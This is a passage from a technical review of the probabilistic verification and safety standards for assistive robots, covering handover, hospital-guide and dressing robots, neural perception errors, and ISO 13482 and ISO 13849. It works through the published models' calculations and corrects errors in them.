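| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Trial with ten people, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Corrected simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Formal model with measured sensor errors | 99.9995% |
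| The same, with one reading per sensor | 90.0% |
| The same, with grip failures | 88.2% |
| The same, with a software crash | 88.0% |

The first disagreement arose because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the part before the handover, which the formal model did not allow. The original test also missed these drops because it started only after the sensors had detected a ready person. The researchers rewrote the test to start when the robot grasped the part. They then had the real robot pick up and carry the part 100 times, and it dropped it only three times. The fault also happened on the real robot, but less often than in simulation, so they gave the simulated robot more realistic masses, materials and joint limits.

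In the trial with people, two handovers failed because of the grip, seven because the robot did not detect the person's pull, and three because it lost track of their hand. The researchers adjusted the simulation to match the trial. For example, they lowered the simulated person's minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1 newton by trial and error, because participants had pulled more gently than expected in the failed handovers.

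Putting the measured error rates into the formal model hardly changed its result, which exposed a mistake. The model let each sensor take repeated, independent readings until the robot timed out after 100 seconds. With a 7.1% chance of missing a pull at each reading, the pressure sensor would miss three times in a row only about once in 2,700 times. But the 7.1% was the share of handovers in which the sensor failed, and someone who pulls too gently at one reading will probably do so at the next. The researchers therefore allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, and the calculated success rate fell to 90.0%.

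The corrected simulation also revealed a fault that had not appeared in the trial. In one of 500 runs, the robot's software crashed because its motion planner did not respond in time. The researchers added this fault to the formal model as well.

### How much the agreement proves

Webster and colleagues argue that the agreement between all three methods gives more confidence in the trial's result. However, the final result of the formal model is simply the product of four success rates, for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the software:

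0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The first three rates came from the same 100 handovers that produced the 88%, so the model was almost certain to agree with the trial. The simulation was not independent evidence either, because the researchers had adjusted it to reproduce the same failures. A stronger test would use the models to predict the success rate for a new group of people before they took part in a trial. The disagreements were more informative than the agreement because they exposed faults in the robot, the models and the tests.

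The average also doesn't show how much participants differed. Four had no failures, while two had seven of the twelve between them. If the next user is exchangeable with the ten participants, they have at most a 1 in 11 chance of doing worse than the worst participant, who completed six handovers out of ten. Most users would probably not be exchangeable with this group, because eight of the ten had experience in robotics and everyone practised until they had succeeded three times in a row.

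The other requirements show why the researchers needed more than one method. The robot is supposed to start at restricted speed, but it moved too fast in 20 of 98 recorded trials and 63 of 500 simulations. (The paper's text gives 78 violations in the trials, but its table lists 78 passes and 20 failures, and the table better fits the description of the fault as occasional.) Another rule limits the speed of the robot's hand within 10 centimetres of the person. The simulated person never came that close, so the simulation never tested this rule. Real people did come that close, and the robot obeyed the rule every time.

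### Releasing to someone who is not ready

The requirement against wrongful assistance received much weaker support. Every participant was ready in every handover, so the trial never tested it. In the simulation, the robot met the requirement in all 53 runs that tested it, but the test defined "ready" as positive readings from all three sensors, so it could not detect a release caused by a false reading.

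The formal model gave a probability of 1 that the robot never releases the object to an unready person, but such a release was impossible in the model. The modelled person was always ready, and the researchers had set the rate of false positives to zero because the trial had produced none. They acknowledge that a trial without unready people cannot measure that rate.

Suppose someone is looking at the part and touching it but has not taken its weight. Under the model's original assumptions, the robot will let go if only the pressure reading is wrong. If each sensor is right 95% of the time, this happens with probability 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 4.5% per check. Over ten independent checks, the probability of at least one wrongful release is 37%.

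To measure this risk, researchers could ask people to look at the part and touch it without taking it. If the robot held on in all of 299 independent attempts, they could be 95% confident that it would wrongly let go in fewer than 1% of such cases.

Because of the same definition of "ready", the simulation tests missed cases where the robot wrongly withheld the object. The simulated robot passed all 446 tests of the requirement to release the object to a ready person, while the real robot passed 88 of 98. Webster and colleagues attributed the difference to the definition and recommended changing the test.

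### Patients who tire and make their own choices

BERT 2's modelled user never gets tired, but a hospital patient following a robot may need to rest. Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, modelled a robot that leads a patient along a hallway. They used hybrid automata, which are models with a set of states, such as walking and resting, and equations for how quantities change over time in each state. For someone who starts fully rested, fatigue *F* after walking for *t* seconds is

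*F* = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

where λ sets how quickly the person tires. With the chosen value of 0.005, fatigue reaches 0.78 after five minutes and 0.99 after 15. It falls during rest, but any that remains counts towards the next walk, and the patient passes out if the total reaches 1. Someone who sets off with a fatigue of 0.2 would pass out after about five and a half minutes of walking.

The modelled robot started and stopped at random, regardless of the patient's fatigue. The probability that the patient would pass out while the robot was moving was negligible for the first five minutes but exceeded 90% after two hours. This reveals a design fault, though it does not estimate a real risk because the hallway in the model was endless. Lestingi and colleagues recommend that the robot monitor fatigue and wait when the patient needs a rest, for example if the patient falls too far behind.

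In *Model-Driven Development of Service Robot Applications Dealing with Uncertain Human Behavior*, Lestingi, Bersani and Rossi present a later version of the model that adds choices and differences between people. They draw each person's rates of tiring and recovery from bell curves. When the robot's controller tells a person to stop walking, the person obeys with a set probability. People may also stop without being told, depending on a simulated coin toss meant to approximate free will.

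A coin toss models each refusal as independent of the last, but real refusals often share a cause. A patient who is in pain or distrusts the robot may ignore one instruction after another. If every patient ignores 10% of instructions at random, the chance that a patient ignores three in a row is 0.1%. That chance rises to 10% if one patient in ten ignores every instruction and the rest ignore none, even though the average refusal rate is the same.

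### How many simulated runs are enough

Equations for fatigue make the model too complicated for an exact calculation, so Lestingi and colleagues used statistical model checking. The software, called Uppaal, simulates the model many times with different random choices and counts how often the requirement holds. To be confident that the observed share is within ε of the model's true probability, except with probability δ, it is enough to run

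*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent simulations. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05, and *N* = ln(40) / 0.005, which rounds up to 738. A margin of 1 point would take 18,445 runs. This formula, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality, works for any model and any true probability. Uppaal calculates a confidence interval from the results as they arrive and stops when it is narrow enough, which took about 400 runs in the hospital study.

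More runs reduce sampling error but do not correct errors in the model of human behaviour. In one scenario, the first model predicted a 95% chance that the robot would finish its tasks within 340 seconds, but the observed rate was 80.5%, a gap that more runs would not have closed.

### Learning the human model from recordings

The first model was too optimistic because the only human actions it included were standing and walking. People in the tested scenarios also ran, carried loads and sat down, and patients tired faster than expected. The controller makes people rest when they are too tired, so this extra fatigue delayed the robot's work.

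Lestingi and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns the missing states from recordings of fatigue and actions. It has two parts, a learner that builds the model and a teacher that answers the learner's questions from the recordings:

1. The learner asks which fatigue equation best fits what happens after a sequence of actions.
2. It asks whether the observed rates could come from a bell curve already in the model.
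3. If they could not, it adds a new state. For example, fatigue falls during both sitting and standing, but faster during sitting, so sitting becomes a separate state.
4. The teacher looks for a recording that contradicts the model, and the learner revises the model if there is one.

The process ends when the teacher finds no contradiction. It took 37 minutes with 5,407 simulated recordings and increased the number of states from two to ten. The researchers then used the learned model to recalculate the chance of success in the original scenario and five new ones.

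| Scenario | Time limit | First model | Learned model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and patient, used for learning | 340 s | 95.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Doctor and patient, second version | 600 s | 95.0% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| Doctor and patient, third version | 580 s | 95.0% | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| Two doctors and two patients | 1,500 s | 93.7% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Two robots, one doctor gets the medical kit | 1,200 s | 95.0% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
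| Two robots, the other doctor gets it | 1,200 s | 91.2% | 81.3% | 80.0% |

Each calculated figure has a margin of error of 5 percentage points. With the first model, the observed rate was outside this margin in all six scenarios. With the learned model, it was inside the margin in three scenarios and no more than 1 point outside it in the others. The observed rates are also uncertain, by roughly 8 points in the five new scenarios, which had about 100 runs each (500 in total).

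The improvement shows that the algorithm can recover behaviour that the designers left out of the first model. However, it learned from recordings of automated characters in a simulator, so it could not discover anything that the simulator lacked. The tests were more realistic because they used fatigue measurements from physical trials and had a real person control the characters' actions. Three of the new scenarios also used a real robot. The researchers chose simulated people partly to spare patients the strain of hundreds of trials, but patients may behave in ways that neither the simulator nor its operator reproduced.

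The algorithm also does not yet learn how likely people are to choose each action, such as running instead of walking, although Lestingi and colleagues plan to add this. These probabilities may change as a patient recovers or gets used to the robot, so a robot in long-term use might have to recalculate them.

### Adding a perception system's errors

A model can represent a learned predictor's errors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the predictor gives each answer in each true situation. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) shows how to combine such a table with the robot's controller to form a Markov chain. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environmental condition, because a network's errors may depend on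 those conditions.

For a handover, suppose a network classifies the person as "reaching" or "holding", and the robot lets go when it reports "holding":

| True state | Network reports "reaching" | Network reports "holding" |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 95% | 5% |
| Holding | 2% | 98% |

After each correct report of "reaching", the person has a 50% chance of completing their grasp before the next one. Let *d* be the probability that the robot drops the object. This happens if the network is wrong now, or if it is right, the person is still reaching, and the robot drops the object later:

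*d* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × *d*

The probability of a drop is 0.05 / 0.525, or 9.5%, almost twice the network's 5% error rate. For a slower user, with a 10% chance of completing the grasp between reports, it is 0.05 / 0.145, or 34%. With the same network, the robot drops the object more than three times as often for the slower user. The 2% error in the second row only delays the release.

This calculation treats errors as independent of one another, the same assumption that made Webster and colleagues' first model misleading. If an unusual hand position causes an error, the network may keep making the same error. Engineers could add the hand position to the state so that the chain can represent a run of errors, but they would then have to measure the error rates for each position.

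### Intervals instead of exact error rates

Measured error rates are themselves uncertain. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, therefore give each rate a range. They developed the method for a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. The network's chance of detecting the obstacle depends on distance, so they build the model in three steps:

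1. They divide the distances into bins, such as 40 to 45 metres.
2. For each bin, they calculate a confidence interval for the average detection rate. If the network detected the obstacle in 90 of 100 images, the 95% interval would be about 82% to 95%.
3. They widen the interval because detection can improve or worsen within a bin. They fit a smooth curve of detection rate against distance, then extend both ends of the interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin. If it changes by 7 points, the example becomes 75% to 100%.

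To be 95% confident that all the intervals are right, the researchers use the union bound to divide the permitted 5% error between the bins. With 20 bins, each interval needs 99.75% confidence and so is wider than in this example. Smaller bins contain fewer images, which also widens the intervals, but the intervals for larger bins need more widening in the third step.

The model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a crash for any detection rates inside the intervals. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies in this range with the chosen confidence under two assumptions. The model of the car and its controller must include everything they could do, and the true detection rate must change no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. They report that the second assumption largely held in their experiments but leave its theory for future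 work.

The method was tested in a driving simulator with a stationary car as the obstacle. In 500 runs that started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the braking car crashed 330 times, so it avoided a crash in 34% of runs. The calculated range contained the observed safety rate, with its margin of error, for every bin width tested. Without the widening step, the range contained it only for small bins, and the result from a model with single estimated rates never did. However, the calculated range was wide, especially with large bins.

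The confidence intervals may be too narrow because they treat the 181,000 images as independent. The images came from 500 approaches, and successive images from one approach look much alike. The approaches were also made at 6 metres per second, whereas the car in the braking test started at 20. Using the images for that test assumes that detection depends on distance but not speed.

A model of an assistive robot could use probability intervals for human behaviour as well as for sensor errors. In the handover example, suppose the network wrongly reports "holding" between 3% and 7% of the time, and the chance that the person completes a grasp between reports is between 10% and 50%. The probability of a drop is then between 5.8% and 43%. A clinic could narrow this range by measuring how quickly its own patients grasp objects, but it would have to repeat the measurements if the robot's movements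 changed.

Some choices have no known probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) leaves such choices open in a model of someone walking along a pavement, avoiding obstacles and collecting litter. The model uses learned values to give probabilities for the person's steps, but it assumes that only the nearest obstacle affects the person and does not specify which one matters when two are equally near. The researchers treat the robot and the person as players in a game and look for the robot's best plan under the least favourable choices. This is more cautious than giving each option equal probability, but it takes a lot of computing. For a grid of only 8 by 8 squares, the model had 16 million states and took more than 20 hours to build.

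### A controller that depends on a driver's attention

An assistance gate often depends on a person's condition, whereas the network in the braking study detected a parked car. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes an unfinished system that monitors the driver in cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Glasses track the driver's eyes, and a smartwatch measures heart rate and sweating. A neural network uses these readings and data from the car to predict whether the driver would respond to a request, how quickly, and how well they would then drive. Its accuracy on the three predictions was 96%, 93% and 83%.

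The system uses the predictions to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller then decides which alerts to give and whether to slow the car. To design the controller, the researchers model how attention changes under each combination of alerts and speed, using rates they would estimate from studies of drivers. Even with two alerts and two speeds, there are more than 100 trillion possible controllers. A search algorithm generates candidates, and a model checker calculates each one's expected risk, nuisance to the driver and progress with the journey.

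Calinescu and colleagues consider the network accurate enough because the car can stop by itself if the driver does not respond. This fallback may mean stopping in a motorway lane, so the design gives the manoeuvre its own risk value.

The model uses a single attention level for both the driver's true state and the network's estimate of it. The calculated risk therefore leaves out the danger that the network classifies an inattentive driver as attentive and the controller gives no alert. The researchers plan to reduce this danger by lowering the estimated attention level for readings where they have not verified that the network is robust to small changes. To include the danger in the calculation, they would need to track the true and estimated levels separately and connect them with a confusion matrix. Building that matrix requires an independent measure of the driver's attention, such as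 how they respond to actual requests to take over.

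## A dressing robot that recalculates its risk as it works

The models of handover and hospital robots use probabilities that engineers set before the robots start work, so the results go out of date when a patient tires or recovers. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues argue in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* that software which changes its own behaviour needs continued verification while it runs. Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to a robot arm that helps someone put on a jacket in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*. Their design updates its probabilities during dressing, recalculates the risk, and slows or stops the arm if the risk is too high.

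The hazard in their model is a snag, in which the garment catches while the robot keeps pulling. The dressing planner by Li and colleagues limits the impact of a collision but does not account for slow pulling on a caught garment. The robot commits wrongful assistance if it keeps pulling on a snagged sleeve, and wrongful withholding if it gives up on a sleeve it could have freed.

### Ten states with unknown probabilities

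The model is a parametric Markov chain with ten states, which means its transition probabilities are symbols instead of numbers. The table follows the model's code, which Rafiq and colleagues published with an extended version of the paper.

| State | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| 0. Dressing | Continues without a snag (*p*₉), detects a potential snag (*p*₂), or misses one (the rest) |
| 1. Potential snag | Keeps monitoring (*p*₃), starts recovery (*p*₄), or the snag escalates undetected (the rest) |
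| 2. Undetected escalation | Abort |
| 3. Dressing complete | Move home |
| 4. Choice of recovery | Ask the person for help (*p*₅), try alone (*p*₆), or abort (the rest) |
| 5. Help from the person | Fails and returns to state 4 (*p*₈), or clears the snag (the rest) |
| 6. Recovery by the robot | Clears the snag (*p*₇) or tries again, and aborts after a set number of attempts |
| 7. Snag cleared | Dressing starts again |
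| 8. Abort | Move home |
| 9. Moving home | Stays there (*p*₁₀) or starts dressing again (the rest) |

A time limit also applies in states 0 and 1. When it runs out, the model counts the dressing as complete.

Because the probabilities are symbols, a model checker can solve the equations once and produce a formula. For the three-state handover model, the probability of eventually releasing the part correctly is *a*/(1 − *b*), where *a* is the chance of a correct release at each check and *b* is the chance of waiting. If the user's tiredness lowers *a* from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises *b* from 0.08 to 0.38, the robot substitutes the new values and gets 96.8% instead of 97.8%, without running the model checker again. The formulas for dressing are longer, but substitution is just as quick, so the robot can monitor its risk while it works.

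Rafiq and colleagues set two main requirements. The probability of eventually aborting must be at most 0.1, and the probability of eventually completing the dressing must be at least 0.9. Their other requirements limit the expected penalty for undetected escalation, reward the robot for clearing snags, and require it to finish within the time limit in at least 95% of cases.

The requirements come from an earlier hazard analysis, *Safety assessment review of a dressing assistance robot*, in which Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues warn that the uncertainty people bring to assistive tasks is hard to cover with established methods. A formula can only calculate the risk of hazards included in the model.

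### Learning from each snag

The robot starts with an estimate of each probability and adjusts it after every relevant event:

new estimate = *c*/(*c* + *k*) × starting estimate + *k*/(*c* + *k*) × weighted average of observations

Here *k* is the number of observations so far, and *c* sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh the starting estimate. An observation is 1 if the transition happened and 0 if it did not. Its weight is α^(−age), so older observations count for less when α is above 1.

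Suppose the robot initially estimates that a person will fail to clear a snag 5% of the time, and *c* is 16. It asks for help four times, once per dressing. The person succeeds twice and then fails twice. If age is the number of dressings since the observation and α is 1.25, the weights from oldest to newest are 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. The weighted failure rate is

(0.8 + 1) / (0.512 + 0.64 + 0.8 + 1) = 0.61

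and the new estimate is

(16/20) × 0.05 + (4/20) × 0.61 = 0.16

Without ageing, the weighted average would be 0.5 and the estimate 0.14. The difference is small after four observations, but after hundreds of successes an unweighted average would barely change if someone's hands became weaker.

Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq (2011) introduced the ageing weights for web services in *Using Observation Ageing to Improve Markovian Model Learning in QoS Engineering*. In their simulations, the version with ageing detected a brief drop in a service's reliability that the version without it missed. They also warn that strong ageing makes the estimate swing with the latest few events. With an α of 1.25 per dressing, the weighted average never contains more information than about nine equally weighted observations, however long the robot has worked for someone.

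The robot also has no direct observations of the most dangerous transition, missing a snag, because it cannot record a snag it failed to detect unless someone reports it afterwards. The probability of missing a snag is therefore calculated as 1 minus the sum of the other two probabilities in state 0.

Even transitions that the robot could observe may be too rare to appear in its records. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) gives this as the reason to verify with confidence intervals instead of single estimates. If a person clears all of their first 20 snags, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The formulas in the dressing study take single numbers, so their results don't show this uncertainty.

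### How many snags one user must produce

The user's own data and the starting estimate have equal weight when *k* equals *c*, and the user's data reach 90% of the weight when *k* is nine times *c*. Rafiq and colleagues do not give a value of *c* or α for the dressing robot, but the two earlier papers on the update rule give values for web services.

The later paper, *Adaptive Model Learning for Continual Verification of Non-Functional Properties* (Calinescu, Rafiq and colleagues, 2014), gives a rule for choosing both settings from the accuracy required. For the weighted average to be wrong by 5 percentage points or more at most 5% of the time, it must contain as much information as 2,000 equally weighted observations, and *c* comes to about 2,300. The rule is cautious, since the formula from the hospital study requires only 738 independent observations for the same accuracy.

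The next table applies these settings to someone who needs to help with two snags a day.

| Setting | *c* | Snags for half the weight | Snags for 90% of the weight | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 simulations | 50 | 50 | 450 | 7 months |
| 2014, fixed | 500 | 500 | 4,500 | 6 years |
| 2014, chosen for accuracy | 2,300 | 2,300 | 20,700 | 28 years |

A web service that produces two to ten observations a second reaches 2,300 in 4 to 19 minutes. A dressing robot with the same setting would base its risk estimate mostly on data from other people for more than three years.

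With a smaller *c*, the estimate adapts sooner but overreacts. With a *c* of 5, one failure at the first request would raise it from 5% to 21%. The ageing rate, α, also needs adjusting. The earlier papers used an α of 1.001 per second, which would reduce a snag's weight to less than 3% after an hour and to almost nothing after a day. The 2014 method avoids this by adjusting α to the average gap between observations.

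Until enough snags have occurred with the user, the calculated risk depends on the starting estimates. Clinicians could shorten this period by basing those estimates on people with a similar disability, or by provoking harmless snags in a supervised session. No choice of *c* helps with a sudden spasm, which the force sensors and the arm's basic controller must handle.

### Checking the formula for undetected escalation

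Rafiq and colleagues give this formula for the probability *P* that a snag eventually escalates undetected:

*P* = (100*p*₃*p*₂ + 98*p*₂ − 99) / (88*p*₂ − 100)

With *p*₂ = 0.9 and *p*₃ = 0.1, the formula gives −1.8 / −20.8, or about 0.09. With *p*₃ = 0.3, it gives 16.2 / −20.8, or about −0.78, which cannot be a probability. The version later published by Springer has the same formula.

The formula is algebraically correct for the model, as a derivation from the code shows. Rafiq and colleagues allowed only two time steps for the dressing when they generated it. Undetected escalation can then happen in three ways:

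- The robot misses a snag at the first step, or avoids a snag at the first and misses one at the second. The probability is (1 − *p*₂ − *p*₉)(1 + *p*₉).
- The robot detects a potential snag at the first step, but it escalates undetected at the second. The probability is *p*₂(1 − *p*₃ − *p*₄).
- The robot starts recovery, with probability *p*₂*p*₄. Whether it clears the snag or aborts, dressing eventually starts again from the beginning, where the risk is again *P*.

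Adding these gives an equation for *P*, whose solution is

*P* = [(1 − *p*₂ − *p*₉)(1 + *p*₉) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₃ − *p*₄)] / (1 − *p*₂*p*₄)

Setting *p*₄ = 0.88 and *p*₉ = 0.1, the constants used by Rafiq and colleagues, turns this into their formula. Their formula therefore holds only when these constants keep all the probabilities valid. In state 1, *p*₃ + 0.88 must be at most 1, so *p*₃ cannot exceed 0.12. In state 0, *p*₂ cannot exceed 0.9. At *p*₃ = 0.3, the probability of undetected escalation from state 1 would be 1 − 0.3 − 0.88 = −0.18, which explains the negative result.

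| *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₃ + *p*₄ | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.88 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.18 | −78% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.18 | 63% |

The paper nevertheless lists a range of 0 to 1 for both *p*₂ and *p*₃, though only about 11% of the combinations in that range are valid. The Springer version says the formula is valid when 88*p*₂ − 100 is greater than 0, but this would require a *p*₂ above 1.13, which is outside that range. The Springer version also clips results to between 0 and 1, so the robot would treat −78% as zero risk. Clipping does not catch the error in the last row of the table, where impossible inputs produce a believable 63%.

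According to a footnote in the Springer version, the model rescales probabilities where necessary so that they add up to no more than 1. The formula does not include this step. If it did, the result in the last row would be 70%.

The formula also contradicts the paper's account of *p*₃. Rafiq and colleagues describe *p*₃ as the probability that the robot keeps monitoring a snag without starting recovery, and they place the high-risk zone where it is close to 1. In the formula, a higher *p*₃ lowers the risk, from 52% to zero over the valid range when *p*₂ is 0.9. This happens because the model has only two time steps. If the robot detects a potential snag at the first step and only monitors it at the second, the model ends there and counts the dressing as complete.

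The fixed value of *p*₉ causes a more serious practical problem because it means that only 10% of steps in state 0 pass without a snag. For someone whose clothes rarely catch, each step might have a 95% probability of no snag, 4.5% of a detected snag, and 0.5% of a missed snag. With *p*₃ = 0.1 and *p*₄ = 0.88, the general formula gives a risk of 1.1%. The published formula takes only *p*₂ = 0.045 from these step probabilities, counts nearly all the remaining probability as missed snags, and gives 98%. A robot that used it would be most likely to stop helping the people who have the least trouble. Repeated snags would raise *p*₂ and lower the calculated risk.

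Engineers could avoid both errors by keeping *p*₄ and *p*₉ as symbols and updating all of a state's outgoing probabilities together. Calinescu, Johnson and Rafiq showed that their update rule then keeps the sum of these probabilities at exactly 1. The software should also reject invalid inputs instead of clipping the result.

### What "eventually" counts

The model starts dressing again after an abort, so "eventually" can cover several attempts. This doesn't change the chance of eventually aborting, because the first abort already counts. But a robot with some chance of finishing an attempt now has a 100% chance of eventually completing the dressing, because it keeps starting again until it finishes. It therefore meets the 90% requirement however often it aborts. The only exception is a robot with a *p*₁₀ of 1, which may stay at home permanently.

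Rafiq and colleagues used *p*₂ = 0.9 and *p*₃ = 0.1 in the escalation formula. With these values, each pass through the dressing task in the model has a 19.0% chance of finishing, a 1.8% chance of undetected escalation, and a 79.2% chance of starting recovery. About 26% of recoveries end in an abort, and the rest clear the snag and lead to another pass.

| Outcome | Until the first abort or completion | With restarts |
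|---|---|---|
| Abort | 54% | 54% |
| Completed dressing | 46% | 100% |
| Undetected escalation | 4% | 9% |

With these values, the robot would far exceed its 10% limit on aborts and still satisfy the completion requirement as written. Rafiq and colleagues say their formulas cover both requirements, but present formulas and results only for undetected escalation and clearing a snag. A better completion requirement would be a 90% chance of finishing before any abort. It should also exclude dressings that end with a snag unresolved, which account for 18 of the 19 percentage points in each pass.

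The risk also depends heavily on the number of time steps. With the same probabilities, undetected escalation rises from 9% with two steps to 44% with three and 86% with four. More steps give snags more chances to occur, and in the model, dressing restarts from the beginning after each snag is cleared. Engineers would have to match the length of a step to the arm's actual movement before these percentages could describe a real dressing.

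Restarts also affect the formula for clearing a snag. Rafiq and colleagues conclude from it that reliable help from the person can make up for poor recovery by the robot, and vice versa. With the values in their example, the formula supports only the first claim. The probability of eventually clearing a snag is 68% if the person always succeeds and the robot never does, but 32% in the opposite case, which is below the 50% that the paper marks as the safety threshold. This is because the formula fixes *p*₆ at 0.05, so the robot tries to free the garment by itself in only one recovery decision in 20.

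A high score on this measure is not necessarily good for the user, either. A dressing without snags never reaches the "snag cleared" state, so a controller that maximised this probability alone could raise its score by causing snags and then clearing them.

### A trigger that is looser than the requirements

The proposed design uses the formulas as an assistance gate. When a calculated risk passes a threshold, the arm switches to gentler movement or aborts. Rafiq and colleagues give the example of an escalation risk above 0.5.

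The 50% threshold for escalation risk is too high to enforce the paper's own 10% limit on abort risk. In the model, undetected escalation always leads to an abort, so the risk of an abort is at least as high as the risk of escalation. A robot that waited for the threshold could already be at five times its permitted abort risk. Even a 10% threshold would leave no room for failed recoveries, which also end in aborts.

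The paper's cost limit would take effect much earlier. It multiplies the probability of undetected escalation by a penalty of 10 and places the robot in an "Alert Zone" when the result reaches 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 3%. At a probability of 9%, the robot would be in the alert zone under the cost limit but in the safe zone under the probability limit. Designers would have to decide which limit takes priority.

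The gate's response also needs checking. If it aborts every time the calculated risk is high, it reduces undetected escalation but causes more aborts. The model doesn't include this feedback, so the formula cannot give the risk of the complete closed loop. The model also assumes that the arm can always move home after an abort, although backing away could worsen the snag.

### Trials of the force and speech responses

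The results from the formulas are calculations. Rafiq and colleagues have not yet tested the risk monitor with people and plan to use simulators first. Trials with people have covered only the basic controller, which responds to snags through force sensors and to discomfort through speech. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes those trials and leaves runtime verification to future work.

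Two healthy members of the research group took part, and the snags were deliberate. The controller used force thresholds of 15 and 35 newtons. For comparison, Hao and colleagues ended a dressing trial when the force passed 18 newtons. When a snag escalated, the robot either asked the person for help through a chatbot or changed its path to free the garment.

| Response to a snag | Trials | Snags | Escalated snags | Resolved after escalating |
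|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person for help | 12 | 75 | 31 | 25 (81%) |
| Recovery by the robot | 9 | 39 | 23 | 20 (87%) |

All three baseline trials ended in an emergency stop, which suggests that the two responses let the robot continue after snags that would otherwise have ended the task. The difference between 81% and 87% is too small to show that either method is better, given so few snags from only two people.

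Six aborts occurred in the 12 trials with human help. If each abort ended a separate trial, the failure rate was 50%, compared with the 10% limit in the formal requirements. The deliberate snags made this rate higher than it would be in ordinary use, but people who need help dressing may be less able to free a sleeve than the researchers were.

The model has no route from a potential snag back to normal dressing, although 44 of the 75 snags in the trials with human help never escalated. In the model, a snag can only remain under observation, go to recovery or escalate undetected. Adding the missing route would change every formula, and more trials could provide an estimate of its probability.

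Three further trials tested how the robot responds to discomfort. When a participant reported pain, the robot slowed down in stages and could then abort, which it did in two of the trials. Stopping for someone in pain is the right response, but a limit on all aborts would count it as a failure. This conflict does not arise yet because the snag model leaves out discomfort. If engineers add discomfort to the model, they will need a limit that covers only aborts after a failed recovery and a separate requirement that the robot stops when the person asks.

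## What safety standards and regulators ask for

Researchers who test an assistive robot can choose their own targets, such as the dressing robot's 10% limit on aborts, but a company that sells one has to meet standards and laws. Many of these rules deal with broken parts, but a robot with a learned gate can also hurt someone while every part works if its predictor misjudges what the person is doing.

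### Failed parts and wrong predictions

The main international safety standard for assistive robots outside medicine is ISO 13482. In June 2026, the current edition was still *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), and its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The replacement may have been published since, because Intertek, a certification company, refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its webinar notice *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. However, *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, a paper from September 2026, still cites the 2014 edition.

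The 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things, robots that physically assist a person, and robots that carry people. It excludes medical devices, so it can apply to an exoskeleton that helps a warehouse worker but not to one that a doctor prescribes after a spinal injury.

The standard treats "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions" as a separate hazard, so it addresses wrong predictions. According to *Robots at your service*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, makers must reduce the chance of an incorrect decision and limit the harm if one occurs. For example, a robot that carries people should check that its passenger is seated before it moves. BSI also describes a companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, with methods for testing how reliable a robot's decisions are.

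A 2024 ISO draft of the second edition keeps a clause on autonomous decisions and adds a chapter on wearable robots. The chapter's hazards include loss of power, assistive forces, assistance that takes a joint beyond its range, and "unharmonized and uncoordinated motion". The last presumably includes an ankle motor that pushes at the wrong point in a stride.

Both editions tell makers to consider whether the figures in ISO 13855, a standard on how fast people approach machines, suit the robot's users, especially elderly people and children. Thumm and colleagues took their top human speed of 2 metres per second from ISO 13855, so anyone who used that figure for a home robot would have to justify it. ISO warned in 2014 that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from collisions.

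ISO 13849 covers the parts of a control system that perform a safety function, such as stopping an arm when someone presses the emergency button. It grades each function from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Ding and colleagues list what determines the level:

- how far the design duplicates its channels
- the average time before a channel fails dangerously
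- the share of dangerous failures that self-checks detect
- how well the design resists a single cause that disables several channels

Suppose the single relay that cuts the motor's power fails dangerously once every 100 years on average. That is once in 876,000 hours, or 1.14 failures per million hours, which falls in level c. If a self-check catches 90% of those failures in time to stop the robot safely, the rate drops to 0.11 per million hours, which falls in level d. This simplified calculation leaves out the other factors in the list.

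None of these factors measures whether a prediction is right. The controller in the ankle boots tested by Tourk and colleagues was active in about 16% of unfamiliar outdoor windows, which can happen without any component failing. ISO 13849 also has software development rules that help prevent coding errors, but a correctly coded network can still mistake a shallow staircase for a ramp.

ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) offers a more precise calculation using Markov chains. In the draft, ISO cautions that such models assume constant failure rates and that users must check whether this holds. The assumption is reasonable for many electronic parts, but less so for learned prediction, because its errors cluster around particular people and movements.

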